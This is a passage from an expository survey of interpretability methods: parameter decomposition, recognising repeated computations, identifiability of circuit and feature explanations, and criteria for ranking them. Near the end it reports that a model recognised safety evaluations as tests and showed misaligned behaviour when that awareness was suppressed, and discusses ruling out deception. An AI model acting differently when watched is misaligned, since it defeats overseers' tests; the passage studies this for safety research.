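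A narrow choice of inputs can also make the divisions too coarse. For the two import prompts in Goodfire's four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, whereas the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the method may merge two subcomponents in the same matrix if they always act together in a fixed proportion on the chosen inputs, because those inputs give no way to tell them apart.

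All versions of parameter decomposition can miss backup mechanisms. If either of two parts is enough on its own and having both makes no difference, the method can mark the first as important and the second as unneeded. Changing the second part then doesn't affect the output, so even a perfect adversary can't expose the mistake. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed the problem in a small network trained to copy a number in two redundant ways. They also found preliminary signs of it in the CSS decomposition, though not for the import prompts in the 12-layer model. Someone who deletes all the parts the method finds for a capability could therefore leave a working copy behind.

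## Recognising one computation repeated in many places

Networks contain multiple copies of some computations because they have to apply the same operation in many places. The network needs these copies, whereas it could do without a backup mechanism. Splitting the weights into separate parts doesn't reveal this repetition, because a list can describe each part correctly without showing that they all do the same thing.

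### A convolution written as an ordinary matrix

A convolution applies one small filter at every position of its input. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) defines each weight as depending only on the difference between the positions of the input and output it connects. A locally connected layer has the same short-range connections, but every connection can have its own weight.

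We can work out a small invented example by sliding the filter (2, −3, 1) over six inputs. The filter fits in four places, so there are four outputs, and the ordinary weight matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & -3 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & -3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Twelve of the 24 entries are nonzero, but three numbers and the rule that the filter moves one place at a time specify them all. A list of the 12 nonzero weights is perfectly faithful and easy to read, but it misses the main fact about the layer, that it applies one operation four times.

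Rank-one subcomponents have the same problem. The matrix has rank 4, so any split into rank-one parts needs at least four of them. The most natural split gives each row its own part, but the resulting list doesn't show that the four parts are shifted copies. If the third row contained an unrelated filter, such as (5, 4, −7), the list would have the same length and form.

The rule also makes it clear that shifting the input pattern shifts the output pattern by the same amount, which a reader would have to work out from the list. For example, the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, −3, 2, 0), and moving the 1 one place to the right gives (0, 1, −3, 2). For a layer of realistic size, nobody could read the list. A 3 × 3 filter fits into a 224 × 224 greyscale image in 49,284 places, so its nine numbers produce 443,556 nonzero weights.

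### Making the copies share their weights

When a network learns its copies separately, they are rarely identical, so someone who claims a repetition has to show that the differences don't matter. A direct test is to force the copies to share one set of weights:

1. Say which parts are the copies, and which transformation turns one into another. In the convolution, it is a shift of one place.
2. Undo the transformation on each copy, and average the results into a single template.
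3. Replace every copy with a transformed version of the template, and leave the rest of the network alone.
4. Run the network and compare its outputs with the original's.

Suppose the four filters in a trained layer are (2.1, −3.0, 0.9), (1.9, −3.1, 1.0), (2.0, −2.9, 1.1) and (2.0, −3.0, 1.0). Their average is (2, −3, 1). If all six inputs are 1, the original outputs are 0, −0.2, 0.2 and 0, and sharing the average weights makes all four outputs 0. The size of the loss depends on what later layers do with a difference of 0.2, so the tester has to run the whole network.

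The result also needs a baseline, because sharing weights has little effect on the loss if the network barely uses them. The recovery score that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used for single weights works here too, with deletion of the copies as the baseline. If the original loss is 2.00, and it rises to 2.05 with shared weights and to 2.50 with the copies deleted, the recovery is 90%. If deleting the copies raised the loss only to 2.06, the recovery would be only 17%. As a second control, the tester can force the same number of unrelated parts to share weights, which should raise the loss much more.

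A filter wrongly counted as a copy can distort the test for the others. If the fourth filter were (2, −3, −1), the template's last weight would fall to about 0.5, and the template would work less well in all four places. Leaving out each filter in turn would show which one doesn't belong.

The tester should compare the altered network's outputs with the original network's outputs, not with the right answers. If the copies differ only because of independent noise in training, averaging four of them halves the noise. The altered network might then be more accurate than the original but reproduce its mistakes less accurately. The tester also shouldn't retrain the network after sharing the weights, because the other weights would adapt and success would show only that some network can do the task this way.

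### Rotated copies in an image classifier

InceptionV1, the network whose curve detectors researchers rewrote by hand, is convolutional, so copies of each detector at different positions are built in. It also learned other kinds of copies. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes ten curve detectors that respond to the same shape at different orientations. Other families respond to one pattern in several colours or sizes, or to mirror images such as dog snouts that point left and right.

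They call this equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x),$$

so that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. For the curve detectors, $g$ rotates the image on the left-hand side, and on the right-hand side it moves each activation to the detector for the new orientation. If the ten detectors were evenly spaced, turning the image by 36° would pass every activation on to the next detector. The researchers checked this by rotating images that activate one detector and seeing whether the others respond as expected.

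The weights have the same symmetry. If $T$ is the transformation, then approximately

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}.$$

Four early curve detectors, with orientations 90 degrees apart, connect to four later ones through 16 grids of weights. Each early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation, and the pattern of weights in the grids rotates with the detectors. If the symmetry were exact, the 16 grids would be rotated copies of just four, one for each difference in orientation. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function pasted throughout a program, which a reader needs to understand only once.

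The symmetric weights are better evidence of repetition than similar responses, because they are part of how the network produces those responses. But the researchers chose neurons with especially clean weights for these illustrations. They also report that some families have missing members, and that one neuron in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception that a shared template would leave out.

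Researchers came close to testing weight sharing by training a new model on the same kind of images as InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. The model developed detectors for curves, boundaries and fur like those in InceptionV1. The researchers had predicted this and could have been wrong, so the result suggests that the families of rotated copies are real. But the new model had its own weights, and its accuracy was "abysmal" without tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse InceptionV1 would perform if its own copies shared weights.

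Researchers may have missed some curve detectors only because they were looking at single neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested their features with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known detectors, and others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered. One neuron that responded to two very different orientations split mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. The double-curve feature weakened when Gorton raised the penalty on active features.

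This makes the family look more complete, but because of feature splitting, we can't infer how many copies the network has from the number of features. The weight-sharing test would help, since it checks whether one template, rotated to different angles, can replace the whole family.

### Filters that networks learn for themselves

In the first layer of a fully connected image network, every neuron is connected to every pixel. Olah and colleagues state that if such a network learns a visual task, its first layer will consist of variants of the same edge-like filters at different positions, orientations and scales. Other experiments suggest that this happens only under certain conditions.

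In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) separated the effects of a convolution's two ingredients, local connections and shared weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a shallow convolutional network reached 87.1% accuracy. A version without shared weights reached 85.9%, and a fully connected version reached 78.6%, so most of the benefit came from local connections.

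Ordinary training gave the fully connected network dense filters, although neighbouring weights tended to be similar. Neyshabur then used a training rule called β-LASSO, which pushes every weight towards zero and deletes those that fall below a threshold. The filters became local, and accuracy rose to 85.2%. The rule contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, so this information must have come from the data. These experiments show that a network can learn local filters, but not that it repeats the same filter in different places. Neyshabur left weight sharing to future work.

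In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) did find repeated filters in a simpler setting. They generated 28 × 28 images in two classes that differed in the distance over which pixels tended to have similar values. The images had sharp edges, and their statistics were the same at every position. A fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons classified them with over 98% accuracy, and about half of its neurons developed local filters. The rest learned wave-like patterns that covered the whole image.

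To measure how local a filter $w$ is, they used the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

A filter that reads a single pixel scores 1, one that reads four pixels equally scores 0.25, and one that reads all 784 equally scores about 0.001. The score rose during training for the local neurons and stayed very small for the others.

To find what caused the local filters, the researchers ran a control experiment that replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. The network still did the task almost as well, but none of its filters became local. So for convolutional structure to emerge, the data must have higher-order structure such as edges, not just the same statistics everywhere.

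The repetition was clearest with one-dimensional inputs of 100 pixels. A network with 301 hidden neurons learned local filters that together covered the whole input. When the researchers lined up five of these filters, the filters closely resembled one that a real convolutional network learned on the same task. But this took about ten million training inputs, and Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks don't develop this structure by themselves in ordinary image classification.

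In theory, copies of a computation may differ because they have had too little training, even if the task calls for identical ones. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) analysed two networks that learn to imitate a convolutional one. One shares its filter across $P$ positions and the other has a separate filter at each. If the positions are uncorrelated and each has a very large number of features, both networks follow the same course of learning, but the one with separate filters needs exactly $P$ times as many training steps.

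The advantage of sharing a filter can shrink on natural images, which are strongly correlated across positions. Mori and Weber found that separate filters led to a lower final error when the labels were noisy and both networks used the same learning rate. When they tuned each network's learning rate to the length of training, separate filters did better in short runs and a shared filter did better in long ones.

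### Modular addition

Copies of an algorithm don't have to look like shifted or rotated pictures. In modular addition, a network receives two numbers and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 + 8 gives 3.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, summarise the first detailed account, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in 2023. Nanda's group found that a small transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It does this at between three and eight frequencies, where the frequency $f$ says how many times the numbers go round the circle. The score of a candidate answer $c$ is then roughly

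$$\sum_f \cos\frac{2\pi f (a + b - c)}{n}.$$

At frequency 1 on the 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These angles add up to 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so the lead is small. At frequency 5, each step around the clock is 150° instead of 30°. The angles again add up to the position of 3, but its neighbours now score −0.87. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong one scores 1.

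An explanation that describes the circuit for each frequency separately would miss that the circuits all do the same calculation, each with a different frequency. McCracken and colleagues show this by relabelling the inputs. If we read a frequency-5 neuron's responses in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on, its angle goes up by 30° at each step, as a frequency-1 neuron's does in the usual order. After this relabelling, neurons with different frequencies have the same template.

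They also tested the template in a way that resembles weight sharing. They fitted simple sine waves to the neurons in networks of one to four layers, replaced the real values with the fitted ones and measured accuracy. In ordinary multi-layer networks, they could replace every neuron in every layer and keep accuracy at 100% across most of the training settings they tried. In transformers, this worked only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves that depend on $a + b$. This is strong evidence because a sine wave has only a few adjustable numbers, while a network that adds modulo 59 has 3,481 possible inputs.

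The number of copies varies more between networks than the template does. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about $n/2$ frequencies, but networks with an extra layer or a trainable embedding learn only a few. McCracken and colleagues prove that a few can be enough. By their formula, five random frequencies modulo 59 give at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. Modulo 5,900, nine are enough. The researchers don't know why some networks learn so many more.

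### The clock and the pizza

Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that networks can do modular addition in two different ways. A "clock" network adds the two angles in its attention layer, while a "pizza" network averages the two points on the circle. For 7 and 8 at frequency 1, the average lies at 225°, and later steps have to double this angle to reach 90°. When the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is zero and the angle is lost, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Zhong's group found that training settings influence which version a network learns, and that one network can contain both.

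McCracken and colleagues propose that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder after division by 12. For example, remainders of 0 and 3 give a remainder of 3. A network can similarly combine overlapping sets of candidate answers. A frequency-1 neuron might be active when the answer is 10, 11, 0, 1 or 2, and a frequency-5 neuron when it is 0, 2, 5, 7 or 10. If both are active, the answer must be 0, 2 or 10, and other neurons can narrow it down further.

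This account covers both kinds of network because it doesn't specify how a neuron becomes active on its set. It therefore summarises well what the frequencies have in common, but it doesn't establish whether a given network adds angles or averages points. The proposal also extends to the networks that combine permutations, where it builds on the account by Stander's group. Wu and colleagues turned that account into a proof but got no useful accuracy guarantee, so the extension is less secure than the results on addition.

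In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm. They grouped all the neurons that belong to one representation and studied the shape formed by their joint activity. Across hundreds of circuits, the shapes were equivalent in networks with fixed and trainable attention. If this is right, earlier researchers saw two algorithms because they looked at individual neurons and weights. The two 2025 papers share their lead authors, though, so confirmation from another group would be valuable.

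### One part used for several tasks

A network can also repeat a computation by reusing the same weights. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one MLP block for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. An explanation with separate circuits for months and weekdays might be faithful on each task but would count these neurons more than once.

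*Assign and Add* (2026) reports something similar in a small model that does modular addition with either numbers or variables that stand for them. Attention finds the values, and the same attention output and MLP then add them in both cases. Just before the MLP, activations were much more similar for two prompts with the same underlying sum than for prompts paired at random. Similar activations suggest a shared circuit but don't prove it, because two different circuits could use the same activations. Removing the shared part and checking whether both tasks fail would be a better test, especially if the model's other abilities survive.

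Transformers also apply the same weights at every token position. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* includes a case in which the model has to close an angle bracket after reading an opening bracket, "u", a comma and "v". In Goodfire's graph for this prediction, one key subcomponent in the second layer matters at both the opening bracket and the comma. It has the same label in both places, so a reader can see that it is one part used twice.

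Repetition across layers is harder to see. In the same graph, attention in the second and fourth layers carries information forward from earlier tokens, and Goodfire describes both as generic previous-token behaviour. The two layers use different weights with different labels, so the written descriptions are the only evidence that this is one operation. Descriptions can be too loose to establish that. For example, at least six subcomponents of one weight matrix have labels about predicting the rest of an emoticon, and the labels are not specific enough to tell whether the subcomponents are copies or do different jobs.

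### Parts that act at different positions

Goodfire's method for grouping subcomponents can't group such parts, and it can also fail to join the parts of a single operation, because it is based only on whether two subcomponents matter at the same token position. An induction head, which continues a repeated sequence, needs a query at the current token and a key at an earlier one. These two parts work together but may never matter at the same position.

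Suppose again that there are 1,024 groups, but that the query subcomponent matters at 100 positions and the key subcomponent at 100 others. The formula for groups gives a description length of $2{,}000 + 200\alpha$ if the two are kept separate. Merging them creates a group that matters at all 200 positions, for a length of $2{,}000 + 400\alpha$. Merging therefore makes the description longer for any positive $\alpha$, even though neither subcomponent can do the computation alone.

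A better method would compare the positions that attention connects, checking whether the key matters at the token the head attends to whenever the query matters at the token it attends from. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that the current method ignores any saving from correlations between positions.

### Scoring the recovery of a repetition

Even if the grouping worked across positions, the complexity formula would not give a lower score to copies of one computation, because it depends only on the number of groups, their ranks and how often they matter. If the four rows of the small convolution always matter together, they form a group of rank four, which gets the same score as a group of four unrelated filters. Counting the edges in a circuit has the same drawback, because it counts every copy in full.

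Description length could be shorter for networks that repeat a computation if the description included a rule for placing the copies. Neyshabur proves a bound in which a network's description length is the length needed to list its distinct weights plus the length needed to specify which connections share them. For the 3 × 3 filter on a large image, nine 16-bit weights take 144 bits, and a short rule places them. If the same nine values were scattered at random over the 443,556 connections, specifying the value at each connection would take about 1.4 million bits, so equal weights save much less when they follow no pattern.

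Ingrosso and Goldt use a more direct measure for filters. They break each filter into waves of different frequencies, discard the information about where the waves start, and compare what is left. Two shifted copies of a filter then match perfectly, but so do a filter and its negative, or a filter and its mirror image, such as (2, −3, 1) and (1, −3, 2). The measure is therefore useful for finding possible copies, which then need a closer check.

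Other measures test for symmetry in a network's behaviour. For example, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how close a trained network is to being equivariant to a transformation such as a shift or a rotation. Such measures can't replace a test of the weights because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a network can be equivariant without having transformed copies of its neurons.

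Two methods from 2025 and 2026 come close to giving a general score for recovering repeated computations, but neither does. McCracken and colleagues measure how well one template fits many neurons and whether the network stays accurate when the template replaces them, but the template is specific to modular addition. Goodfire's clustering works on any weights but cannot record that two parts are copies.

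Convolutional networks would make a good benchmark, because their repetition is known in advance. A tester could write a trained convolutional layer as an ordinary matrix, shuffle its rows and columns, and run a decomposition method on the result with no information about the original layer. The score would be the share of the filter's placements that the method recovers, along with the error in the recovered filter. A locally connected layer with unrelated filters would serve as a control, since any repetition found there would be a false positive.

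## Choosing between explanations that pass the same tests

A benchmark with a known answer can show that a method is able to find the right explanation. But in an ordinary network, nobody knows the answer in advance, and several explanations may pass every test. Identifiability is the question of whether the criteria single out one explanation. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can uniquely determine its parameters.

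### Listing every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

They searched in both directions that researchers usually take. Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork with everything else deleted and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Starting from algorithms, they took a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

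The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. The other search covered only two formulas. Both aligned perfectly with the network, and there were 159 ways of placing them in it. In a second XOR network, four of the 56 formulas up to a certain depth aligned perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

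The number of explanations depended partly on training. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Training to a very low error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that aligned with the network, but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of readings rose. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had more than one explanation.

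Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### How different the candidates are

Many of these explanations conflict less than one might expect from the numbers. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in the second XOR network. In some, a certain first-layer neuron is a NAND gate, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. In others, it is a NOR gate, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Both readings fit because the neuron is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. Whether it looks like NAND or NOR depends on where the researcher sets the threshold between 0 and 1. With three values instead of two, a researcher might say that the neuron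 counts the inputs that are 1, which covers both readings.

Other explanations differ only in situations that never arise without intervention. If two first-layer neurons compute NAND and NOR, a later neuron could compute "NAND or NOR", or it could just copy NAND. The two descriptions disagree only when NOR is 1 and NAND is 0, which no input produces. A researcher could force that combination by intervening on the two neurons, and the later neuron's response could then be evidence for one description over the other.

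Some of the conflict remains, because the four aligned formulas had already passed a test based on swaps. The same variable could also be placed in either of two neurons, which matters to anyone who wants to edit the network.

### Features that change from run to run

Larger networks have too many candidate explanations to list, but researchers can repeat a method and compare the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

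For autoencoders with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared between runs. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger autoencoders reduced it. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had labels that predicted their activity very well, so an accurate label doesn't mean that another run would find the same feature.

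Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often, and their labels were more likely to mention fragments of words.

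The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. A small example shows how features can change while the region stays the same. Suppose one run finds features along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds the directions

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

The highest cosine similarity between features from the two sets is 0.67, so no feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold. But each set spans the whole space, and the runs differ only in how they divide it.

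Changing the size of the autoencoder changes the features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't divide into smaller ones). When they inserted features from large autoencoders into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had been incomplete.

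One way to test whether an autoencoder's features are atomic is to train a second autoencoder on their directions. In one such test, the second autoencoder broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Training an autoencoder to use few features at a time can lead it to learn combined features like this. With three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two to represent a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and use only one.

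### Circuits that change with the analysis

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions to test how much of a group of neurons a model needs. One such question goes from *The Lion King* to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one. In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in the example).

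Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of the results. Finding that 12 neurons change an answer therefore doesn't show that all 12 are necessary or that they work as a unit.

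Different circuits may still be samples from a set of interchangeable ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes this from 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence. The circuits had different edges, but in every model except the smallest, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that published methods can lead to different explanations of how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including the search method, the ablation and the score. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Of all pairs of statements, 73.2% differed. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the next most common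 to late layers. When the circuits were the same size and the statements didn't mention size, 27.1% of pairs still differed.

Mahale also found that the circuits agreed in their behaviour barely more often than chance. This needn't contradict *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which kept the search method fixed and varied the prompts. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, which may be too few to do the task. Circuits found by one careful method may well be interchangeable, but that isn't true of every method.

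### Whether one explanation is the right one

One response to these results is that a network has one correct division into parts, and researchers need stricter tests to find it. The weights are fixed and every intervention has a definite result, so two accounts of the mechanism that really differ should imply different results for some intervention. Gerasimov and colleagues' results fit this view, since the most important features appear in nearly every run. Goodfire has a similar hope for parameter decomposition, where components that met all its requirements would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms.

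Researchers have suggested several ways to tighten the criteria. Méloux and colleagues favour a fuller use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation accounts for every state of the network and gives a causal reason for anything it leaves out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that circuits be consistent across inputs and specific to their task. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, while neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when researchers swap in equivalent examples.

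Nobody has shown that such criteria would leave only one explanation. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the simplest or sparsest candidate still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. An explanation that meets the stability criterion can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

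Another view is that several explanations can be right because they answer different questions. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try autoencoders of several sizes and use the one that suits the task. Someone studying how a model represents colour needs a feature for "blue", while someone studying road signs may prefer one for "blue square". Explanations can also differ in kind. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks as finite-state automata, which are lists of states and the transitions between them. An automaton and a circuit could both correctly describe the same network.

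This defence doesn't cover everything Méloux and colleagues found, because they fixed both the question and the kind of simplification in advance. Two accounts can both be right if they differ in their level of detail, but not if they place the same variable in different neurons and each neuron is supposed to be its only location.

One could also require only that an explanation predict what the network does and help people control it. If two explanations agree about every input and every change that anyone will make, it makes no practical difference which is true. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give identical predictions. This standard still excludes many false explanations. The rival formula for the larger of two numbers predicts every output correctly, but it would mislead anyone who tried to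 change the output by setting the hidden neuron to zero. The standard is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which inputs and changes will matter.

Philosophers have debated similar positions about nature. Realists about natural kinds think that some divisions, such as those between chemical elements, exist whether or not anyone draws them. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Theodore Sider imagines a universe filled half with red fluid and half with blue. Its inhabitants ignore this boundary, divide the universe along a diagonal and invent a word for each side. Everything they say may be true, but Sider thinks they are mistaken because their words don't match the world's structure. Describing the three-dimensional example with the rotated directions would be the same kind of mistake if the rest of the network used the three axes as separate quantities.

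John Locke held that nature provides similarities but people draw the boundaries between species. John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" holds that there are many sets of real divisions, and that which one to use depends on the purpose. Botanists long placed garlic in the lily family, and cooks, who have no use for that family, could group it differently without either being wrong. Bas van Fraassen asks even less of a theory, only that it be right about what people can observe. His position is harder to apply to neural networks, because researchers can observe every number in them and disagree instead about how to group the numbers.

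Researchers can also test a proposed joint in a network more directly than in most of nature, by changing the part on one side of it. If they can do this without disturbing the other parts, and unrelated methods keep finding the same part, it is reasonable to call the division real. Such joints may exist in only some regions of a network.

### Ranking two candidates

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask which of two competing explanations people should prefer. They were motivated partly by the disagreement over networks that combine permutations. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

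| Virtue | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data already collected |
| Precision | How narrowly it limits what people should expect to see |
| Unification | How well it connects separate observations |
| Simplicity | How few entities it needs, or how short its description is |
| Fruitfulness | How well it predicts data that nobody had when proposing it |
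| Hard-to-varyness | Whether small changes would make it worse |
| Lawfulness | Whether it rests on general principles about neural networks |

They also require an explanation to be consistent and falsifiable. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They regard compact proofs as promising because the method covers many of these virtues.

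Some virtues have precise definitions. The value of explaining observations together, which they call co-explanation when it concerns data already collected, is

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs, and explanation $E$ is that both carry the same signal. The probability that both are active is 1/2 under $E$, but 1/4 if their separate probabilities are multiplied. $E$ therefore gains $\log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1$ bit each time both are active. This rewards explanations based on finding the same computation in two places.

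An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases $\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$, where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy and $k$ is complexity. We can apply this to two of the formulas that aligned perfectly with the second XOR network:

$$\text{Short: } \neg((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B))$$

$$\text{Long: } \neg((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)) \wedge (A \vee B)$$

The short formula gives 1 unless both inputs are 1 or neither is. The long one adds the condition that at least one input is 1, which never changes the answer. Both formulas give the four correct outputs with certainty, so the logarithm of their accuracy is 0. If each operation adds one bit of complexity, the short formula scores −5 and the long one −7. The long formula isn't hard to vary, because deleting the extra condition improves it, and the short formula is also simpler.

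Interventions can reverse this ranking. In the long formula's alignment, a neuron in the second layer holds the value of everything before the final "and". If a researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but sets this neuron to the value it takes on (1, 0), the long formula predicts an output of 0, because neither input is 1. The network must output 0, since the alignment has an IIA of 1. The short formula's alignment doesn't include this neuron, so it gives no prediction. If a formula loses one bit for each yes-or-no result it doesn't predict, three such results lower the short formula's score to −8, below the long one's −7.

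The short formula is therefore a better summary of what the network computes, and the long one is a better account of how the second layer contributes. For a mechanistic explanation, the results of interventions should count as data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't say how to weigh one virtue against another, so people can still reasonably disagree. But a judge with two candidates can narrow the disagreement:

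1. Put both explanations in the same terms, and discard differences that are only a change of label.
2. Look for an input or an intervention on which their predictions differ, and try it.
3. If nothing separates them, try deleting each part of the longer one, and see what it can no longer predict.
4. Report every explanation that survives, along with what each leaves unexplained.

### How much faithfulness is enough

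The purpose of an explanation also determines how faithful it needs to be. To edit a model, people need an accurate account of the parts they plan to change and of what else depends on those parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Goodfire used its weight components to manually rewrite the part of its model that predicts emoticons. The edit was a proof of concept, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples outperformed it. It still supports the explanation, because a false account would probably have led the researchers to change the wrong weights. But it isn't a reason to edit by hand instead of fine-tuning when examples are available.

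An explanation used to find a fault can meet a lower standard, because it only has to suggest something that researchers can check in another way. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

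Ruling out a behaviour is much harder, because the behaviour could be in whatever the explanation omits. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant argues that explaining half of a model's performance is of little use for ruling out behaviours. Suppose a trivial baseline has a loss of 7, a weak model 3 and a strong model 2. An explanation that recovers 80% of the strong model's advantage over the baseline has a loss of 3, so it may cover only what the weak model could already do. The participant estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform at the level of GPT-3.5, and suggests a threshold of about 99% for large models.

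The other participant doubted that useful explanations need to reach 99%. Better models may differ from worse ones in a few crucial places rather than slightly everywhere, and some of the measured loss may come from ablations that put the model in unnatural states. But they thought that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would require something like 99.9%. Even 99.9% may not be enough, because it is an average. An explanation can omit a dangerous behaviour that appears on one input in a million and still match the model on every other input.

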